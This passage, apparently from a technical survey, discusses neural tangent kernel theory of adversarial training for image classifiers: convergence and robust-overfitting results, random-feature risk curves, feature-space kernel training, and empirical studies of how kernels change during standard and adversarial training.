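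The guarantee covers only the attack used in training. If that attack leaves the inputs unchanged, the theorem describes ordinary training. The bound is also weak if no network in B(R) is robust. To show that robust networks exist, Gao and colleagues consider a two-layer network with a smooth activation and a mirror initialization, which removes the large random slope behind the impossibility result of Wang and colleagues. They assume that the NTK's function space contains a function that stays close to the correct label throughout the perturbation ball around each training input. A sufficiently rich kernel satisfies this assumption if balls with different labels do not overlap. A wide enough network can then approximate the function, but their proof for the squared ReLU activation requires a width exponential in the input dimension.

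Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced this to a polynomial width for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, without the step that moves the weights back. They construct a robust function of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ · x),

where q is a polynomial that is close to 1 on perturbed copies of xᵢ and close to 0 on perturbed copies of other training inputs. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and are at least Δ apart. A perturbed copy of xᵢ has an inner product with xᵢ of at least 1 − ε²/2, and a perturbed copy of another input has one of at most 1 − (Δ − ε)²/2. The polynomial has to switch from 1 to 0 within the gap between them, which is Δ(Δ − 2ε)/2. A narrow gap requires a polynomial of high degree and therefore a wide network.

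The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/κ)^(1/γ), where γ = Δ(Δ − 2ε). Random inputs in this setting are about 1.22 apart, so with ε = 0.05 the exponent 1/γ is about 0.7. But if two training inputs are 0.3 apart, 1/γ is about 17, and (n/κ)^(1/γ) is about 10⁶⁷ for 1,000 examples and κ = 0.1.

The constructed function memorizes each training input separately, much like the sum of bumps that attains the bound in the universal law of robustness. The theorem therefore helps explain why adversarial training can reach a low robust loss on the training data, but it does not imply robustness on new inputs.

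### Why the effect can fade with long training

Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020 that long adversarial training can improve robustness on test data at first and then reduce it, an effect known as robust overfitting. Fu and Wang proposed an explanation of this effect in infinitely wide networks trained on the squared loss.

A hard limit on the perturbation is difficult to include in a differential equation. They therefore let the attacker follow the loss gradient for a fixed time S, at a rate ηᵢ(t) that sets the strength of the attack on example i at training time t. In their linearized model, the network's input gradient stays at its initial value ∇f₀(xᵢ). For a network with one output, the output at the attacked input changes during the attack according to

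df/ds = ηᵢ(t) ‖∇f₀(xᵢ)‖² (f − yᵢ).

The error f − yᵢ grows exponentially, so the attack multiplies it by

gᵢ(t) = exp(ηᵢ(t) S ‖∇f₀(xᵢ)‖²) ≥ 1.

The network then trains on these enlarged errors. Let G(t) be the diagonal matrix with entries gᵢ(t), and absorb the learning rate into t. The outputs on the clean training inputs follow

df_t(X)/dt = −Θ(X, X) G(t) (f_t(X) − Y).

Starting from zero output, the solution is

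f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−Θ(X, X) Ξ(t))) Y,

where Ξ(t) is the integral of G from 0 to t. This is the formula for standard training with the matrix Ξ(t) in place of the time t. Fu and Wang call Ξ(t) a regularization matrix, because it contains the whole effect of the attacks. Each diagonal entry acts as a separate training time for one example, and the time runs faster for strongly attacked examples. If every gᵢ equals the same constant g, adversarial training is just standard training at g times the speed, and it gives no robustness that early stopping could not.

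The formula is exact if the ratios between the gᵢ stay constant during training. Fu and Wang state it more generally, but their proof merges a product of matrix exponentials into one, which is valid only if the matrices commute. The long-run result doesn't depend on this step. If r = f_t(X) − Y is the vector of errors, then

d/dt (rᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ r) = −2 rᵀ G(t) r ≤ −2‖r‖²,

so the errors go to zero however the attack strengths vary. The model ends at Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y, the same minimum-norm interpolant that standard training reaches, and the robustness gained along the way disappears. Fu and Wang derive this outcome for small perturbations and argue that large ones could prevent it, but the inequality shows that it also holds for large perturbations in their model.

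The result depends heavily on the attack model. The attacker in the theorem enlarges an existing error, so it has no effect on an example the network already fits exactly. An attacker with a fixed budget could still move the input by ε and cause a loss of about ε²‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², and training against that attacker would continue to reduce the slope. The theorem also lets the input dimension go to infinity along with the width. The norms of the inputs then become very large while the perturbations stay bounded, so the theorem describes perturbations that are tiny relative to the input.

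Hou and colleagues contrast this loss of robustness with the convergence theorem by Gao and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns only the training loss under the training attack. In Fu and Wang's model, that loss can also go to zero even though a fixed-budget attack would still find adversarial examples.

### Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang turned their formula into an algorithm called Adv-NTK, which learns the diagonal entries of Ξ directly instead of letting them grow during training. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images to build the kernel model and another 2,000 for validation. The model has one diagonal entry per image and class, 100,000 in all, and every entry starts at zero. In each of 50 iterations, ten-step PGD perturbs 128 validation images against the current model, and a gradient step adjusts the entries to reduce the squared error on the perturbed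 images. The algorithm is a more flexible form of early stopping, with a separate stopping time for each training image and class. Its attacks use an ordinary l∞ budget, so it does not depend on the simplified attacker in the theory.

They compared Adv-NTK with the plain NTK at convergence and with adversarially trained finite networks. The finite networks had 512 neurons or 256 channels per hidden layer and trained for 20,000 steps. The plain NTK and the finite networks both used all 12,000 images. The table gives robust test accuracy, in percent, under ten-step PGD. "AT" is the finite network at the end of adversarial training.

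| Network | AT, 4/255 | NTK, 4/255 | Adv-NTK, 4/255 | AT, 8/255 | NTK, 8/255 | Adv-NTK, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 30.6 | 9.9 | 27.4 | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 30.4 | 13.7 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 23.0 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 28.7 | 16.2 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | 10.0 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 20.9 |
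| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 18.3 | 5.0 | 29.3 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 19.3 | 6.2 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 25.6 |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 20.1 | 8.0 | 30.5 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | 12.7 | 13.1 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 16.1 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

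Adv-NTK was more robust than the plain NTK in all 20 comparisons and more robust than the final adversarially trained network in 16. In seven of those 16, the finite network's robust accuracy was exactly 10%, the score for always predicting one class, so its training had evidently failed. The fully connected networks with three and four layers trained successfully and were about 2 to 3.5 percentage points more robust than Adv-NTK.

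The final network is also a weak baseline, because Adv-NTK uses validation data to avoid overtraining, while the finite networks had no early stopping. In Fu and Wang's plots of the five-layer networks during training, robust accuracy mostly rose quickly and then slowly declined, and Adv-NTK did not beat the peak. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, even the final network was sometimes far ahead. With three convolutional layers and a budget of 4/255, it reached 57.1%, compared with 22.8% for Adv-NTK. Fu and Wang suggest that the nonlinearity of finite networks gives them additional robustness. Unlike Adv-NTK, a finite network can change its kernel during adversarial training.

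These results also give little evidence that adversarially trained networks revert to standard ones in practice. After 20,000 steps, the three-layer fully connected network still had 30.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, about three times that of the corresponding NTK.

### Why more random features can raise the robust error

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculated the adversarial risk of an adversarially trained random features model with N features and a shifted ReLU activation. Each label y is β · x plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1 and x is a Gaussian vector with d coordinates. The number of examples n, the dimension d and the number of features N go to infinity in fixed proportions. The l2 budget ε stays constant while the inputs' length grows like √d, so ε = 1 is about 10% of an input's length when d = 100.

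At this scale, few neurons are close enough to their kink for the perturbation to switch them on or off. The worst-case error at x is therefore |y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖, up to a term that vanishes as d grows. The gradient also has nearly the same length s at almost every input, and the error y − f(x) on new data behaves like a Gaussian with some variance V. Squaring the worst-case error and averaging gives the adversarial risk:

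V + ε²s² + 2√(2/π) · εs√V.

Here the risk includes the label noise. Hassani and Javanmard show that, to find V and s, one can replace the nonlinear part of the features with independent Gaussian noise. V and s then come from solving a min-max problem in five variables, which a computer can do quickly. Simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 examples closely matched the theory.

Without an attack, the risk peaks when N equals n and then falls as the model gets wider. With three examples per dimension, noiseless labels and attacks of ε up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at a finite N above n, and adding more features raises it. For ε of 1 or more, the risk rises to a peak and then declines, but at every width it stays above 1 + τ², the risk of always predicting zero. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, the risk increases with N over the entire plotted range.

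The formula suggests why adversarial training can produce a model worse than predicting zero. With enough features, the model can make its errors on the training inputs so small that the worst-case training loss stays low even with a steep slope. Suppose εs is 0.5 and a typical training error is 0.1. The worst-case training loss is (0.1 + 0.5)² = 0.36, well below the loss of 1 from predicting zero for noiseless labels. If V is 1 on new inputs, the same slope gives an adversarial risk of 1 + 0.25 + 0.80 = 2.05.

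This is consistent with the universal law of robustness, which gives only a minimum slope for models that fit noisy labels closely. With N parameters and inputs of length √d, this minimum is of order √(n/N). The minimum falls as the model gets wider, but the slope after training can be far above it. A small model that doesn't fit the noise can have a gentle slope, and Hassani and Javanmard note that fitting the training data exactly may not help robustness.

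The same distinction applies to a capacity theorem by Gao and colleagues. It concerns classes of functions that can fit any labels on n well-separated inputs in d dimensions, throughout the perturbation ball around each input. The VC dimension of such a class (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) must be at least of order nd, whereas order n log n is enough for ordinary fitting. Robust memorization therefore requires more capacity, but a model does not have to memorize its training data to be robust on new inputs.

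The true function in Hassani and Javanmard's analysis is linear, so extra nonlinear features do little for a random features model except improve its fit to the training data. For a more complicated function, extra features might reduce V enough to outweigh the steeper slope.

### Perturbing features instead of inputs

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the intractable inner problem by giving the attacker more freedom. Every kernel corresponds to a feature map φ, with K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ and f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. Their attacker adds any vector v of norm at most δ to φ(x), whether or not some input has those features. Since f is linear in the features, the attacker's best choice is to move along f, and the worst-case loss is exactly

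(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm. The training objective is the average of this loss over the training examples, and it is convex.

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a ridge penalty δ²‖f‖² and a third term, 2δ‖f‖ times the average absolute error. The third term makes the penalty stronger when the data are noisy. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that a budget of order 1/√n gives an error on clean data of order σ‖f\*‖/√n, where σ is the noise level and f\* the true function. Kernel ridge regression needs a penalty tuned to σ/‖f\*‖ to get the same bound.

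Repeated kernel ridge regression solves the problem. After each round, the algorithm updates the ridge penalty and gives example i the weight 1 + δ‖f‖/|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|, so examples with small errors count more in the next round. It usually converges within a few rounds, each taking O(n³) time.

A feature budget δ protects against every input perturbation that moves φ(x) by at most δ. The squared distance between two feature vectors is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′). For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), this is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), so the budget covers all input perturbations of length up to

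√(log(2/(2 − δ²)) / γ).

With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.07. The paper's conversion table has δ instead of δ², which would give 0.23 and overstate the protection. The feature-space loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for the covered inputs, but the bound can be loose because most movements in feature space do not correspond to any change in the input.

Ribeiro and colleagues leave the NTK to future work. Converting an input budget into a feature budget is less favourable for the two-layer ReLU kernel. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle ω, the squared feature distance is 1 − (1 − ω/π) cos ω. For small ω this is about ω/π, so the feature distance grows like the square root of the input distance. Moving an input by 1% of its length moves its features by 8% of theirs, and a 10% move in the input moves them by 27%. Even a small input budget therefore requires a large feature budget,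 which shrinks f considerably.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with classical kernels on regression datasets, including Abalone, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The table shows the R² score on test data, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | l2 attack, 0.1 | l∞ attack, 0.1 |
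|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, tuned by cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space training, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space training, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space training, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space adversarial training, l2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space adversarial training, l∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

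With the default budget, feature-space training was as accurate as ridge regression on clean data and clearly more robust. A larger budget improved the score under the strongest attack but lowered the clean score by a third. Input-space training, which targets the attacks used in the test, gave almost the same results as ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that feature-space training did better because it is easier to optimize. If so, the input-space baseline, which ran for 300 epochs with approximate attacks, may not have come close to solving its min-max problem, and a better solver could narrow the gap.

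## How does the kernel change during standard and adversarial training?

In networks of ordinary width, the empirical NTK changes rapidly during the first epochs of training and more slowly afterwards. Adversarial training leads to a different kernel from standard training. To find out how much robustness the kernel itself provides, Loo and colleagues froze the kernel of a ResNet-18 at various stages of training and trained new classifiers with each frozen kernel. Classifiers using the initial kernel had no robustness, but those using later kernels kept much of their accuracy under attack, even when trained only on clean images. However, Loo and colleagues attacked the classifiers only with PGD, which may badly overstate their robustness.

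### Measuring a change in the kernel

To compare two kernels, researchers evaluate both on the same images and treat the resulting matrices K₁ and K₂ as long vectors. The kernel distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

d(K₁, K₂) = 1 − Tr(K₁ᵀK₂) / (‖K₁‖_F ‖K₂‖_F).

For kernel matrices, this distance lies between 0 and 1. Suppose K₁ is the identity matrix for 500 images, so that each image is similar only to itself, and every entry of K₂ is 1, so that all images are equally similar. The distance is then 1 − 1/√500, or about 0.96.

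The distance does not depend on the kernel's scale. This is reasonable for a fixed kernel, because multiplying it by a constant changes the speed of training but not the interpolant that training reaches.

Changes in directions with small eigenvalues also barely affect the distance, because the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If a kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of 100 and 499 eigenvalues of 1, setting all 499 to zero moves the kernel a distance of only 0.024. Fragile eigenfeatures mostly have small eigenvalues, so a kernel could gain or lose many of them and the distance would still be small.

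### A six-layer network on CIFAR-10

Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a network with six convolutional layers over 200 epochs of standard training and of adversarial training, which used 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. They used a constant learning rate and no data augmentation, and always computed the kernel on the same batch of about 250 images.

The kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down during both standard and adversarial training. It rotated further under adversarial training, but almost stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under standard training, its norm kept increasing until late in training and ended up orders of magnitude larger.

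Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust model should be more conservative in rating two images as similar, which would keep the kernel's entries small. But the norm also depends on the size of the weights. In a bias-free ReLU network with seven layers of weights (the number here, counting the linear output layer), the kernel grows as the twelfth power of the weights' scale. Increasing every weight by 20% would therefore make the kernel about nine times as large without changing any classification, so the difference in norm is weak evidence about robustness.

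The change in the eigenvalues is more informative. Tsilivis and Kempe measured the share of the kernel's squared norm that belongs to its 20 largest eigenvalues,

(λ₁² + … + λ₂₀²) / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

This share rose during adversarial training and remained significantly higher than under standard training. The part of the kernel from the top 20 eigenvalues also rotated about as much as the whole kernel, whereas under standard training it rotated less. Adversarial training therefore changed both the leading eigenvectors and their weight. Methods with a fixed kernel cannot make these changes.

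Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the network learns new robust features and depends more on them. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They showed that robust eigenfeatures have large eigenvalues only for the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks, and did not attack the eigenfeatures of the kernels after training. Also, a larger eigenvalue means only that training fits an eigenfeature sooner, so the final prediction may still use the others.

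On MNIST, a smaller network behaved similarly when trained with PGD attacks. Training with one-step FGSM attacks instead reduced the share of the top eigenvalues below its level in standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

### Linearized and centered training

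Tracking a kernel does not reveal how robust a classifier built on it would be. Loo and colleagues tested this by adapting a design from *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, a 2020 study of standard training by Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues. They trained a network normally up to some epoch, stored its weights w_t as a checkpoint, and then replaced the network by its first-order expansion around them:

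f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w_t) + ∇_w f(x; w_t) · (w − w_t).

Training this model is called linearized training. The model's kernel is the empirical NTK at the checkpoint, and it stays fixed because the model is linear in w. But the prediction still includes the checkpoint's output f(x; w_t), along with any vulnerability the network has already acquired.

Centered training removes that output and trains only the linear part:

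f_cen(x; w) = ∇_w f(x; w_t) · (w − w_t).

The centered model initially outputs zero for every input and has to learn the task again from the checkpoint's features. With the squared loss, centered training amounts to kernel regression on the labels, while linearized training amounts to kernel regression on the checkpoint's remaining errors.

If the checkpoint already fits the training labels, the linearized model has almost nothing left to learn and stays close to the original network. The robustness of the centered model depends only on the kernel and the second stage of training.

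In the second stage, Loo and colleagues also froze the running averages in the batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's activations, because letting these averages change would have changed the features. When they did this for centered training on one kernel, clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 30.8%, although the kernel moved a distance of only 0.0012. A small kernel distance therefore doesn't guarantee that two models behave alike.

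Tsilivis and Kempe briefly tried linearized adversarial training on their six-layer network, starting from epochs 0, 25 and 50. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate. The earlier they linearized the network, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

### Robust accuracy on frozen kernels

Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using either standard or adversarial training, and then ran centered training for another 100 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD attacks with an l∞ budget of 4/255.

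| Frozen kernel | Clean second stage: clean accuracy | Clean second stage: robust accuracy | Adversarial second stage: clean accuracy | Adversarial second stage: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 34.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| After standard training | 85.1 | 41.4 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | 79.7 | 55.5 | 81.2 | 57.5 |

Ordinary adversarial training, without a frozen kernel, reached 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy. Centered training on the final adversarial kernel was slightly more robust, even though its second stage used no adversarial examples. The kernel after only ten epochs of adversarial training gave 62.1%. Centered training takes about twice as much compute as standard training, and adversarial training takes significantly more, so Loo and colleagues propose stopping adversarial training early and finishing on a frozen kernel.

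Adversarial training on the initial kernel gave no useful robustness and brought even clean accuracy down to about 10%, the level of guessing. Some initial kernels do better. At the same budget, Fu and Wang's Adv-NTK reached about 31% with the initial kernels of infinitely wide networks of other architectures. A single random kernel from a network of ordinary width can be much worse than the infinite-width average.

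The 41.4% for the standard-trained kernel is surprising because the network it came from had almost no robust accuracy. The kernel's accuracy also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points. Loo and colleagues attribute the contrast between kernel and network to when the kernel became robust. A trained network's output is the sum of the changes made at each training step, and each change depends on the kernel and the remaining errors at that step. By about epoch 30, the network had fitted nearly all the training data, mostly with early, fragile kernels. The later, more robust kernels had few errors left to correct, so they contributed little to the output. Consistent with this, linearized models, which keep the checkpoint's output, remained fragile.

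At a budget of 8/255, centered training on the adversarial kernel reached 49.2% robust accuracy, compared with 35.8% for ordinary adversarial training, and the standard-trained kernel gave 32.3%. The 35.8% is a weak baseline because the ordinary networks had lost robustness late in training. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) report 55.2% under 20-step PGD, higher than the centered model, for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained at the same budget with TE, a variant of adversarial training that avoids this late decline.

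### How far to trust the 76.2%

Adversarial training on the frozen standard-trained kernel left robust accuracy only 9 percentage points below clean accuracy, compared with 30 points for ordinary adversarial training. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that the first stage may capture the global structure of the task and the second its local structure, or that separating the stages makes adversarial training more stable. The stability explanation does not account for the adversarially trained kernel, which reached only 57.5% even though its second stage was just as separate.

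The attack may also have missed adversarial examples that exist. Loo and colleagues concede that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against centered and linearized ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues defended PGD by starting it from 100,000 random points around an image and finding that the resulting losses were all similar. They checked this for normally and adversarially trained networks, so it is little evidence that PGD is reliable on a model of a different form.

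ReLU units raise a specific concern because the parameter gradients of an ordinary ReLU network jump whenever a neuron switches on or off, even though the network's output is continuous in its input. A centered model's output is a weighted sum of these gradients, so it jumps too. PGD uses the input gradient, which captures the slope between jumps but not the jumps. A wide network has many small jumps, which together act like an additional slope.

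The earlier example with two training points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), illustrates the size of this effect. At the test point (0.8, 0.6), the full gradient of the infinite-width prediction is (1.063, −1.061). Differentiating a very wide centered network between its jumps would give only about (0.795, −0.705), which accounts for 71% of the first-order change under an l∞ attack. Both components still have the correct sign, and the attack succeeds. With thousands of pixels and training images, the part of the gradient that this derivative misses could point in a different direction from the part it captures. Adversarial training on such a model could also flatten only the slope between jumps, which would make PGD fail without making the model robust.

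Nobody has established whether this happened in the ResNet-18, and PGD does work against some centered models, since it reduced the robust accuracy of those using the initial kernel to 0%. But another experiment by Loo and colleagues fits the same suspicion. Starting from the checkpoint after ten epochs of adversarial training, they trained the actual network instead of its linear expansion, again subtracting the checkpoint's output. With a learning rate of 0.0001, clean accuracy was 82.1%, almost the same as with the frozen kernel, but robust accuracy fell from 62.1% to 45.0%. The kernel had moved a distance of only 0.014, an angle of about 10 degrees. Loo and colleagues conclude that the full gain in robustness requires a frozen kernel. The result could also mean that PGD is more effective against the actual network, whose output has no jumps.

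Many defenses once seemed robust because misleading gradients made attacks fail, a problem known as gradient masking. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how stronger attacks defeated these defenses and how AutoAttack became a standard test. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with adaptive step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Square Attack needs no gradients, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) says that including it therefore makes inflated results unlikely. Square Attack would be especially useful against centered models because it measures the output directly and so detects the jumps.

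A simpler diagnostic, from *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), compares the loss at a perturbed input with the value predicted from the gradient at the original input. A large difference means the function is irregular near the data. This irregularity can make one-step attacks fail without making the model robust.

For ordinary networks, robust accuracy is moderately lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Li and colleagues' TE network, for example, had 55.2% under PGD and 50.5% under AutoAttack. A drop of this size from 76.2% would still leave robust accuracy well above that of ordinary adversarial training, but the drop could be far larger for a model with masked gradients. Without an AutoAttack test, the 76.2% and the 41.4% for clean training on the same kernel are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

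### Why attacks from the initial kernel do not transfer

Loo and colleagues also asked whether adversarial examples computed on linearized and centered models fool the fully trained network. Their score is the drop in accuracy from these transferred examples divided by the drop from the network's own adversarial examples. For example, if accuracy is 95% on clean data, 0% on the network's own adversarial examples and 19% on transferred ones, the score is (95 − 19)/95 = 0.8.

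Attacks from the initial kernel had a transfer score of zero. For standard training, transfer rose sharply over the first 15 epochs and then slowly declined, which suggests that the final network's weaknesses resemble those of early learned kernels more than those of the initial or final kernel. At most stages, attacks from centered models were far less effective than attacks from linearized ones. This may be because the centered models use different features from the full network, or because PGD does not work properly on them and so finds perturbations that transfer poorly.

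Adversarial perturbations transfer between kernels and networks in the kernel regime, where the kernel barely changes and the network still uses its initial features at the end of training. In the ResNet-18, however, training replaces those features, and perturbations that exploit them have no effect on the final network. Loo and colleagues conclude that theories based on the initial kernel, such as those of Gao and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues, may not accurately describe adversarial examples in practical networks.

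This conclusion has two limits. First, the centered model on the initial kernel classified only 34.1% of clean images correctly, and low accuracy alone may make a model a poor source of attacks. Second, the finding concerns particular perturbations. A mechanism derived for the initial kernel, such as the harm from fitting noisy labels, could still operate in a learned kernel and produce different adversarial examples.

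### What the leading eigenvectors look like

To visualize the kernels, Loo and colleagues computed the top four eigenvectors of each kernel matrix on 500 training images, using the network's output for the class "dog". Each eigenvector uᵢ corresponds to a direction in parameter-gradient space, given by the sum of the training images' gradients weighted by the entries of uᵢ. For each direction, they optimized one image so that its parameter gradient aligned with the direction as closely as possible, and a second image so that its gradient pointed the opposite way.

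The images for the initial kernel looked like pure noise. Those for the standard-trained kernel showed some object edges but were still hard to interpret. Those for the adversarially trained kernel clearly resembled different CIFAR-10 classes. Loo and colleagues see this as support for the idea that adversarial training purifies a network's features.

Tsilivis and Kempe, by contrast, found recognizable colours and edges in the leading eigenfeatures of initial kernels. The two studies are hard to compare, because Tsilivis and Kempe plotted gradients at a real photograph, and their kernels came from much simpler, infinitely wide networks. The optimized images also depend on how the parameter gradients respond to changes in pixels. If those gradients vary smoothly, the images might be clearer even for the same eigenvectors.

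### Is a robust kernel concentrated or spread out?

Loo and colleagues measured the spread of the eigenvalues by the effective rank. If pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues, the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The effective rank equals 1 if a single eigenvalue is nonzero and n if all n are equal. Adversarial training led to a higher effective rank than standard training, which suggests that the kernel's eigenvalues were more evenly spread. Tsilivis and Kempe instead found that adversarial training tended to put more of the kernel's weight on the top 20 eigenvalues than standard training did.

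The two findings can both be true, because squaring the eigenvalues makes small ones almost irrelevant, whereas many small eigenvalues together can greatly raise the effective rank. Consider two kernel matrices for 500 images:

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Share of top 20, squared |
|---|---|---|
| 40 equal, the rest zero | 40 | 50% |
| 20 equal ones make up half the total, 480 equal ones the other half | 196 | 96% |

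The second kernel has both a heavier top and a longer tail. If adversarial training has this effect, it strengthens a few leading features and adds weak ones, but the published measurements do not establish that it does, because each study used only one of the two measures.

The studies also differ in setup. Tsilivis and Kempe used a plain convolutional network, a budget of 8/255 and one batch of about 250 images, whereas Loo and colleagues' main results come from a ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255 and 500 images balanced across the classes. According to Li and colleagues, both studies computed the adversarially trained network's kernel on perturbed images and the standard network's kernel on clean ones, so some of the difference between the kernels could come from the images. Computing both measures on the same kernels, with clean and perturbed images, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

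Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank for longer, in ResNet-18 networks trained for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Until epoch 100, robust networks had the higher effective rank, as Loo and colleagues had found. The difference disappeared after the learning rate fell at that point. Standard, PGD and FGSM training all ended with similar values, although the FGSM-trained network was not robust. The robust TE network ended with a lower effective rank. Effective rank is therefore not a reliable sign of robustness.

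A different measure, kernel specialization, was more closely related to robustness. It compares how well each class's own kernel matches that class's labels with the average match across the kernels of all classes. A value of 1 means no specialization. Loo and colleagues found less specialization after adversarial training, which they suggest means that the classes share more features. Li and colleagues found that values close to 1 went with higher robustness in their networks, but only when they computed the kernel on perturbed images.

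### Does the kernel settle for good?

In Loo and colleagues' experiments, the kernel was close to its final state after about 30 epochs of either standard training or adversarial training at 4/255. It took longer to settle under adversarial training at 8/255. When they switched from standard to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, but much less than at the start of training. They infer that the standard-trained kernel is closer to the adversarial kernel than to the initial one.

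Li and colleagues found that this stability depends on the learning rate. The kernel stayed nearly constant between epochs 10 and 100, then changed sharply when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, and kept changing until the end of training. Tsilivis and Kempe used a constant learning rate, so they could not have observed this later change.

The studies also differ on when standard and adversarial kernels diverge. Loo and colleagues saw different kernels after the first few epochs, but Li and colleagues found that all training methods first reached nearly the same kernel and diverged only after the learning rate fell. If the early kernel is nearly the same, adversarial examples should matter little early in training. Li and colleagues tested this by training on clean images for the first 100 of 200 epochs and then switching to TE. This cut training time from 18,000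 to 11,500 seconds and lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.5% to 49.0%. Switching at epoch 160 lowered it to 43.2%, so the network needs time to adapt.

They also compared networks whose initial weights came from different distributions. The networks' kernels went through the same phases and gave similar accuracy, but ended up far from identical. Unlike the infinite-width kernel, a learned kernel is not determined by the architecture alone.

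More recent studies of the empirical NTK, which do not concern robustness, also suggest that the kernel can keep changing after a network has fitted its training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained a small ReLU network to add numbers modulo 97. The kernel's periodic structure, which matches the task, continued to strengthen between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that period. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the last layer's kernel matches the labels more closely as a network moves from lazy training to feature learning. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) tracked networks that fit the distribution of momentum inside protons. Six or seven of the kernel's leading eigenvectors were enough to represent the fitted function well, but only if they included directions that the kernel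 acquired during training.

In adversarial training, the inputs change along with the kernel. In *Neural Tangent Kernels Under Stochastic Data Augmentation*, DeOliveira, Chakroborty and colleagues extend the NTK analysis to data that change during training, but they study transformations such as random noise. Adversarial perturbations depend on the current weights, so each change in the kernel alters the data that drive the next change.

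## Do the kernel results hold for networks that learn features?

The kernel results hold only partly for networks that learn features, to an extent that depends on the data. On one kind of data, adversarially trained networks become robust where NTK models cannot. On another, ordinary gradient descent learns features about as fragile as the kernel's. In experiments on simple images, classifiers with fixed kernels withstood attacks better than ordinary networks, although the kernels were not NTKs.

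### Quadratic targets with unlimited data

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) compares four ways of training a two-layer network on one regression task. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. The true function is f\*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B), where B is a fixed symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. The training data is unlimited and noiseless, so wrong labels and a lack of examples cannot make the model fragile. The number of neurons m grows in proportion to d.

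They measure each model's error, which is its mean squared error divided by the mean square of f\*, and its slope, which is the mean squared length of its gradient divided by the same quantity for f\*. A model that always predicts zero has error 1 and slope 0, while a perfect model has error 0 and slope 1.

With the quadratic activation u², every model computes xᵀAx plus a constant for some symmetric matrix A, and training brings A as close to B as the model allows. In the Frobenius norm, the error is ‖A − B‖²/‖B‖² and the slope is ‖A‖²/‖B‖². The training regimes differ in which matrices A they can reach:

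- A fully trained network can reach any matrix of rank m or less without negative eigenvalues, and stochastic gradient descent finds the one closest to B.
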